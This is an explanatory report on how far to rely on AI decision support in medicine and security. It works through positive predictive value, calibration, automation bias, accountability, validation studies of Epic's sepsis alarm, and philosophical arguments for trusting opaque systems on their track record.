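# Trusting AI advice when lives depend on it: reliability, misreading and accountability in healthcare and security

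## What decision support does and how its errors are counted

Decision support is software that gives a person a score, an alert, a match or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, police forces to look for wanted people, armies to sort intelligence, and companies to find intruders in their computer networks. Much of it now runs on artificial intelligence (AI), which derives its rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. Such systems are often opaque, meaning that users cannot follow the steps from input to output. A doctor can ask a colleague why he suspects an infection, but she has to judge an opaque system's output by other means, chiefly by how often such outputs have proved right for patients like hers. Epistemic reliability is the extent to which a system's outputs, in a given setting,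 tend to be true or well supported, and so worth believing.

### Four forms of output

A risk score is a number that represents how likely something is. An alert is a warning that the user did not request. A match links one record to another, and a written recommendation proposes a conclusion or a course of action. The medical examples below are based on those in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The times are approximate and vary by workplace.

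| Output | In medicine | In security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A family doctor reads a patient's risk of future heart trouble and has days or weeks to act on it | A customs officer reads a score for each shipping container and has hours to choose which to open |
| Alert | A hospital doctor prescribing the heart drug digoxin sees a warning of low potassium and decides within a minute or so | A network analyst sees a warning of a possible break-in and has minutes, with more warnings waiting |
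| Match | A specialist receives the treatment guideline that fits a patient's diagnosis and has until the next appointment | A police officer learns that a passer-by resembles a photograph on a watchlist and has seconds before the person is gone |
| Written recommendation | A doctor receives a draft treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment and can revise it over days | An intelligence officer receives a summary of reports with a suggested conclusion, hours before a briefing |

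The time available for a decision limits how much a person can check. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption because it considers the clinician unlikely to have time for the review.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

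A system that raises alerts can err by flagging a harmless case or missing a real one, and four quantities help describe how often it makes these errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the condition or threat is among the cases the system examines. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the system's alerts that are correct.

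Makers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but both start from the truth about a case, which nobody at the bedside or the checkpoint knows yet. PPV starts from the alert, which is what the person actually has in hand. For this reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it the more clinically relevant figure. It follows from the other three:

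PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a correct alert. The denominator adds the share that produce a false alert.

Suppose 10,000 people are checked, 1% of them have the condition, and the system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and misses 10. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 people who don't have it. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, so the PPV is 8.3%, or one alert in twelve. Someone who hears "90% accurate" and takes each alert to be 90% certain overestimates the chance that it is correct by a factor of about eleven.

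The PPV rises when the condition is more common and falls when it is rarer. If 10% of the people had the condition, the same system would raise 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, so half its alerts would be right. Security threats are often much rarer than 1%, and at a base rate of one in 10,000 the system would raise about 1,100 alerts for each correct one. In the original example, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.2%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to almost 48%. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is misleading when the condition is rare. The system in the example classifies 90% of people correctly, but a rule that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

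The same effect appears in real data. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX as their case study, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had cancer. At a cut-off of 10% estimated risk, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 cancers. Its sensitivity was 95%, but its specificity was only 64%, far below the invented system's 90%. The PPV was still 72% because almost half of the women had cancer. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 1% had cancer, fewer than 3% of the alerts would be correct. A buyer therefore needs local validation, which tests the system on the data and people of the place that will use it.

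Error rates alone don't settle whether a system is worth having, because some errors do more harm than others. Having only one correct alert in twelve may be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but intolerable if it is an arrest. In the ovarian case, the 10% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. Compared with giving every woman the major operation, the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours and undertreat 20 with cancer. Those 20 count as much as 180 unnecessary operations, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 operations. Clinicians consulted for the study considered cut-offs from 5% to 40% reasonable, so the net gain depends on a medical judgment as well as on the error rates.

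### Ranking and calibration

A risk score can rank people correctly and still misstate their risk. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between stated risk and observed frequency. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it puts at 20% risk turn out positive.

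ADNEX had a good AUROC of 0.91, but its scores added up to about 353 expected cancers among the 894 women, and surgeons and pathologists later found 434. The model ranked the women well but understated their risk almost throughout. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every score by 100. The order of the women and the AUROC stay the same, but a woman at 90% risk now has a score of 0.9%, and no one reaches the cut-off for major surgery. Conversely, a system that gives everyone the base rate as their score is well calibrated on average but does not distinguish between any two people.

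Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the score is used. A customs officer who can open fifty containers a day needs only to have them ranked correctly by risk. A doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 20%" needs that number to be accurate for similar patients, since a score can be accurate on average but too high for younger patients and too low for older ones. Statisticians can often correct poor calibration by refitting the scores to local outcomes, but this does not change the ranking, so it cannot fix a system that ranks badly.

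### Trust and reliance

Even a well-tested system helps only if people respond to it sensibly, and the word "trust" tends to obscure what that involves. Trust is an attitude towards a system, trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Goisauf (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, observes that the scientific literature often uses "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. A panel of 18 experts, reporting in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), distinguishes them. It says that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and that people can also have "unwarranted distrust" of a system they have good reason to believe.

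Philosophers add a moral element to trust. Most regard it as more than mere reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Annette Baier's 1986 test for trust is whether being let down would be a betrayal rather than just a disappointment. By that test, it is doubtful that anyone can trust software, as distinct from the people who make it and vouch for it. Speaking of reliance on software avoids this problem, and observers can measure reliance.

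How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students expressed low trust in AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Interviews of this kind cannot show how common the pattern is, but they are reason enough to treat a survey of doctors' or officers' confidence in a system as weak evidence of how they use it.

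Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people agree with the system measures neither. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One doctor follows the 80 right ones and rejects the rest, while another follows 60 of the right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80 times, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 40, half from over-reliance and half from under-reliance.

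Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices. The most common settings were education and ordinary business. Applying these results to experienced clinicians or to police officers on the street is mostly extrapolation.

### Automation bias

One cause of over-reliance has a name and a long experimental record. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. (A person can also follow wrong advice without any bias, if everything else in view pointed the same way.)

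The idea comes from aviation. Airlines had automated their cockpits to reduce human error, but psychologists working with NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, suspected that the new aids were causing new errors. Linda Skitka tested this on 80 students with a simple flight simulator, as she describes in *Automation*, her final report to the agency's Ames Research Center. The students kept a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

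The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

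Over the whole session, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for students without it. The aid raised average performance but made them worse on the events where it failed, which an average can easily hide.

Skitka then tested several remedies relevant to human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every directive, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen all made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but did not change errors of omission.

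These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nobody's life depended on the gauges. Expertise does not seem to be a reliable protection, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that experts as well as beginners became complacent about automation when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not overcome this. The FDA considers automation bias more likely in urgent situations because the user has no time to weigh other information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the bias can erode a user's meaningful control of the system, even where the user formally makes the final decision.

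### Four senses of responsibility

When an output is wrong and someone comes to harm, people ask who was responsible, and they may be asking quite different things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort the meanings with the help of a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They count criminal punishment as a form of liability, and they treat accountability as a part of moral responsibility: a person is accountable when she deserves blame. The definitions below are narrower on liability and broader on accountability, which can fall on someone who did nothing wrong:

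- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only or the main one.
- Moral responsibility means having caused the harm voluntarily, with a real chance to do otherwise and a reasonable chance to foresee it.
- Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

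If a nurse gives a wrong dose that a system recommended, and nothing available to her would have revealed the error, she and the software are both causes of the harm. She is not morally responsible, because she could not have foreseen it. She is still accountable in the broader sense, because the hospital can ask her in an inquiry to explain what she did, but Porter and colleagues would not call her morally accountable, because she does not deserve blame. The hospital may have to pay if a court finds that a member of its staff was negligent, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so the software can only be a cause, and blame and legal claims have to go to people and institutions.

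Much also depends on the duties that come with a job, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. They argue that a person should be able to fulfil such a duty with the time and support they have. If a hospital formally makes one doctor the last check on hundreds of alerts a shift, it is fair to ask whether she could ever have performed that duty.

Anyone who examines a decision made on a machine's advice therefore needs to ask whether the output was reliable in that place and for those people, how the person who received it interpreted it, and who was accountable for the result.

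## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse than its maker reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better when given early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis resembles many less dangerous conditions, so doctors are often unsure whether a patient has it. "Sepsis is something we can know occurs with certainty after the fact," the medical researcher Karandeep Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An alarm that identified these patients a few hours before their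 doctors did could save lives.

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released such an alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. The company built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a form of logistic regression. It weights many items in the patient's record, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, and converts the weighted sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

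### The Michigan test

Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on Michigan's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The curve in question plots, for every possible threshold, the share of septic patients the model flags against the share of other patients it flags. A score that carries no information produces a diagonal line with half the area beneath it. At 0.63, the model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Clinicians work at a single threshold, though, and the published counts show what happened at 6:

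| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), the specificity 83% (29,775 of 35,903) and the base rate 6.6%. Putting these into the formula for positive predictive value gives

PPV = (0.330 × 0.066) / (0.330 × 0.066 + 0.171 × 0.934) = 0.12

or about one correct alert in eight. An alert raised the chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%. A nurse who felt reassured because the screen was quiet had almost no reason to be.

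The model added little to what doctors were already doing. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so it flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. Of the 1,709 septic patients it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

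Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore all alerts, including the correct ones, which hospitals call alert fatigue. One alert in eight is correct if staff assess each patient only at the first alert. But scores keep crossing the threshold after that, and *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI tools for the condition, reports about 109 alerts per true case. The Michigan researchers counted alerts but did not observe how nurses and doctors responded to them. The evidence on that comes mainly from journalism. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026) reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

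### Why the figures diverged

Singh, who took part in the Michigan study, did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The two sides had measured different things.

Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined, since there is no single accepted definition. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Dutta and colleagues later compared one set of scores, from a revised version of the model, with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the share of patients who counted as septic ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

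These definitions may not mark the time when a warning would be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. A model could therefore warn clinicians several hours before the official onset and still be too late to help.

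An alarm's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. A patient who stays for a week has several hundred scores. Researchers can count one result per stay, usually the highest score, or treat each score as a separate prediction about the next few hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did both for the revised model. They found that 13% to 26% of alerts were correct per stay, depending on the hospital system, but only 2% to 4% were correct when each score was treated as a prediction about the next four hours.

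The model's accuracy also depends on which patients it is used on. The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to a study of nine hospitals that the university summarised in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick people have abnormal readings for many reasons, so sepsis stands out less. The model looks more accurate when a test includes many people who are barely ill. In Dutta and colleagues' data, two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, which is the more relevant figure for a doctor on a ward.

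### Scores that follow the doctor

The remaining explanation is the most damaging because it concerns whether the model gave doctors any new information. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and since antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, the score rises at a quarter past. At eleven the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have predicted sepsis 45 minutes early, but its score rose because the doctor had already ordered treatment. Statisticians call it leakage when a model's inputs contain traces of the outcome it is meant to predict.

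Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They evaluated the first version of the model three times, using less of the record each time. In the strictest test, they discarded every score after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

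| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so picking a fifth of the patients at random would have worked about as well. Clinicians had acted before the formal onset in 85% of the septic stays, so this row describes the usual situation.

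Leakage probably explains only part of the fall, because any model has less information to use earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without treatment orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop for Epic's model suggests that it relied on doctors' orders, but the comparison also shows that sepsis is hard to predict before anyone suspects it. The study covers one hospital, and an order for a blood culture is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking.

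Even people who follow the field could easily misread these results. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, reported the 0.87 as meaning that the model had "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time". That describes sensitivity, which was 79%, and most of those patients were identified by scores that arrived too late to matter.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

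Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would likely have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

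The point about the threshold is partly fair, since a higher one would normally have made a larger share of the alerts correct. But it would also have caught fewer than the 33% of septic patients the model found at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. The AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so choosing a different one cannot raise it.

Epic also pointed to hospitals that had benefited from the alert, and a randomised trial did find a benefit. Researchers at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomised emergency patients to care with or without the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, reports that among the 598 patients who had sepsis, the alert group had a shorter median time to antibiotics (2.3 hours, against 3.0) and more median days alive and out of hospital in the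 first 28 (24.1, against 22.5). The alert went to a pharmacist as well as to the treating staff, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from having a second person chase the antibiotics. The result is still a reason not to judge an alarm by its AUROC alone, because a mediocre score that staff respond to well may help patients more than a good score that nobody acts on.

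In 2022 Epic released a revised model. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the weighted sum and adopts the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital system can train it on local records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

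| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The revised model beat the original at all four systems. It also held up much better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed suspicion of sepsis, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss in a similar test, although one of their figures fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than it was, but it may not be solved.

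Most alerts remain false, and a hospital cannot copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37, for example, would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. The 60% figure excludes these patients, so the alarm would have caught about 42 of every 100 septic patients at Michigan.

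### Whether alerts save lives

Accuracy studies cannot show that an alarm helps patients. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of eleven studies of machine-learning alerts had measured clinical results.

Bayesian Health sells Epic's best-known competitor, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In May 2026 it became the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, the company's announcement in Health IT Outcomes, reports that TREWS has a sensitivity of 82% and that septic patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The 18% figure comes from an observational study across five hospitals. Staff may respond faster to some kinds of patient or on quieter days,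 and either could explain part of the difference.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the ones that exist are small or hard to interpret. In a trial of 574 septic patients at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

The largest trial is SCREEN, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran on 60,055 ward patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It tested a simple rule, not AI. The alert fired when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure, an altered mental state) within twelve hours. At first the alert ran hidden on every ward, then groups of wards switched to visible alerts one at a time, in random order. According to the summary by Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, 3.2% of patients died in hospital when alerts were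 visible and 3.1% when they were hidden. Adjusted for ward and period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic and the visible-alert periods had twice the share of Covid patients. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment, so the finding depends on the adjustment being correct. More patients in the alert group also started kidney replacement therapy or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. On balance, the trial suggests that prompting staff about sepsis can save lives, but it does not show whether any particular AI score will.

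### Validating the alarm locally

A hospital can test such a model on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues did this with Epic's revised model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US.

The Mass General Brigham team first ran the software silently. For five and a half months in 2024, it scored every adult patient without showing clinicians the results. A visible alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict, because it may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders are part of what makes a patient count as septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model with the alerts switched on and acknowledge that this could have inflated its accuracy, though the rate of sepsis at their sites did not change. A silent test also requires a fixed definition of sepsis and some check that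 the computer applies it properly. To check this, the Mass General Brigham team read 35 randomly chosen records.

At an alert threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of septic patients and flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flags were correct. Across the nine hospitals, it flagged roughly 250 patients a day, of whom 29 had sepsis. Whether this is tolerable depends on which staff have to see the other 221 and what else they would be doing. For patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the best-balanced threshold was 18. At that score, nearly 20% of the flags were correct, but the model flagged more than a third of these patients. A hospital can also suppress repeat alerts for, say, eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make any individual alert more likely to be correct.

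The calibration check compares patients' scores with their outcomes. At Mass General Brigham a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and even at the highest scores fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would have been badly misled, though it was usable for ranking patients.

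An overall result can hide groups for whom the model works poorly, so the team repeated the analysis by sex, race, ethnicity, type of hospital and urgency. The AUROC was somewhat higher for Black patients (0.92) than for white patients (0.88). Urgency made a much larger difference. The model performed worst among patients whom triage nurses put in the most urgent category, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.95 in the least urgent category analysed.

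The last check is for drift, a change in a model's accuracy as patients, treatments and record-keeping move away from the data used to build it. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by STAT which found that the predictive value of Epic's original model fell significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week and saw no drift, but five and a half months is a short period, and nobody was responding to the alerts. Once staff do respond, their behaviour changes the data, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say there is no standard solution to this. At the least, a hospital should keep measuring accuracy for as long as it uses the model, and decide in advance how large a fall would make it retrain the model or switch it off.

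### Who can do this

Validating a sepsis alarm and acting on the results takes analysts who can extract scores and records from the hospital's database, a statistician, clinicians who can judge which patients had sepsis, and a manager who can change the threshold or turn the alarm off. Nearly all the evidence above comes from large academic systems, which have such people. Other hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without validating them.

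Even with a statistician, a small hospital would have too few septic patients to check the model quickly. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group together had 102 during the whole test. If a hospital had 50 cases and found a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 46% and 74%, and a check by subgroup would be almost meaningless. The hospital would have to run the model silently for several years or pool its data with similar hospitals. Failing that, it could use results from a hospital whose patients seem comparable and accept the risk that the patients differ in ways that matter.

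A doctor or nurse cannot do any of this from the bedside. She sees a few of the alerts and learns how some of them turned out, but she isn't shown a list of the patients the model missed. But she can ask her hospital what share of alerts at the current threshold have been correct, and how many septic patients got no alert.

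## The proposal to trust an opaque system on its track record

A doctor who learns how often an alarm has been right, and believes or doubts the next alert accordingly, is relying on an argument that philosophers have worked out in some detail. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs.
2. People can show that a process is reliable in this sense without understanding how it works.
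3. So a clinician can be justified in believing the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow.

If the argument holds, opacity matters less than many critics think, and hospitals should put more effort into testing systems than into explaining them. Both premises are plausible. The main difficulties are deciding what counts as "the process" and who must show that it is reliable.

### Justified belief without understanding

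The first premise is the core of reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Suppose a man has seen good evidence that his tumour is benign, but believes it only because he cannot bear the alternative. For a reliabilist, his belief is unjustified even though it is true and the evidence supports it, because it came from wishful thinking, which often produces false beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because most of the beliefs they produce are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs can be below 100% but should presumably be well above half. The believer need not know why the process works, just as people were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood the retina.

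In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extended the theory to computer simulations and called this version computational reliabilism. They define a process as opaque to a person if she cannot access or check all the steps that would justify its result. It is essentially opaque if no human could, given limited time and memory. Computational reliabilism drops the requirement to follow every step, under which nobody could justifiably believe the results of most large simulations. Goldman had observed that a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine makes the next good cup more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. Durán and Formanek apply the same reasoning to the next result of a reliable simulation.

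Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, brought the idea to medicine with the example of an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff can be justified in believing a dose is right because a reliable system produced it, even though none of them could reconstruct the calculation. Their argument concerns opacity caused by the scale and complexity of machine learning. Systems can also be opaque because a company keeps them secret or because users lack technical training, but a hospital can deal with those problems by negotiating a better contract or training its staff.

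Taken alone, the first premise would justify relying on a reliable process even when a person has no evidence that it is reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts this belief as justified because the process that produced it is reliable, but most people's intuition is that it isn't. A nurse who obeys an excellent alarm that she has been told nothing about is in much the same position. Durán and Formanek avoid this result by requiring researchers who treat a method as reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking so. The second premise is therefore essential, because those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the system's inner workings.

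### What counts as evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. One is verification and validation, which check that a program computes what it should and that its results match observations. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. The other two are a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert judgment. They consider expert judgment weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, and validation much stronger, but they offer no scale for combining the sources. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, regroups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". Applied to the chemotherapy system, they might lead a hospital to ask the following:

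| Indicator | What it covers | A question about the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, data handling, behaviour on unfamiliar data | How often is the dose right for patients whose data the developers did not use? |
| Scientific practice | Whether the software's concepts fit the knowledge of the field | Does "right" mean the dose that worked best, or the dose that past doctors chose? |
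| Social scrutiny | Testing, replication and criticism by other people | Have independent hospitals repeated the test and published the failures? |

Durán insists that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but an AUROC measures only how well the network ranked criminals above non-criminals.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the network's score, however good, does not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, because criminality depends on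 laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what criminologists know about either.

Someone who trusts track records alone could reply that the test was too narrow, and Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more diverse set of faces. But if the labels record whom the police caught and the courts convicted, the network could at best learn to predict convictions, however many photographs it was given. Labels limit medical systems in the same way. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow, which helps doctors diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, so 94% accuracy means that a system agrees with one group's labels 94% of the time, not necessarily that it is right about 94% of cells.

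The best support for the second premise comes from drugs. In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that psychiatrists still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. Doctors could justify prescribing both because they had evidence that patients improved. London argues that medicine's theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so for both drugs and software, careful testing of results is a better guide than a plausible explanation.

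The comparison is persuasive, but it sets a high standard. Drug trials measure whether patients who take a drug do better than those who don't, while many tests of AI systems measure only whether the output matches a label. A developer can also change a model overnight, whereas a tablet's chemistry stays the same from year to year. Aspirin's long record with patients in general was still a poor guide to its safety for children with flu or chickenpox. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver.

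### Which cases the record covers

Suppose a system that answers yes or no about some condition is right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of cases like the one in front of the doctor. If 50 out of 1,000 patients are like this one, the system is right about 30 of them and wrong about 20. It is right about 920 of the other 950, or 97%. The difficult group makes up 5% of the patients but accounts for 40% of the errors, and the doctor cannot learn this from the overall accuracy.

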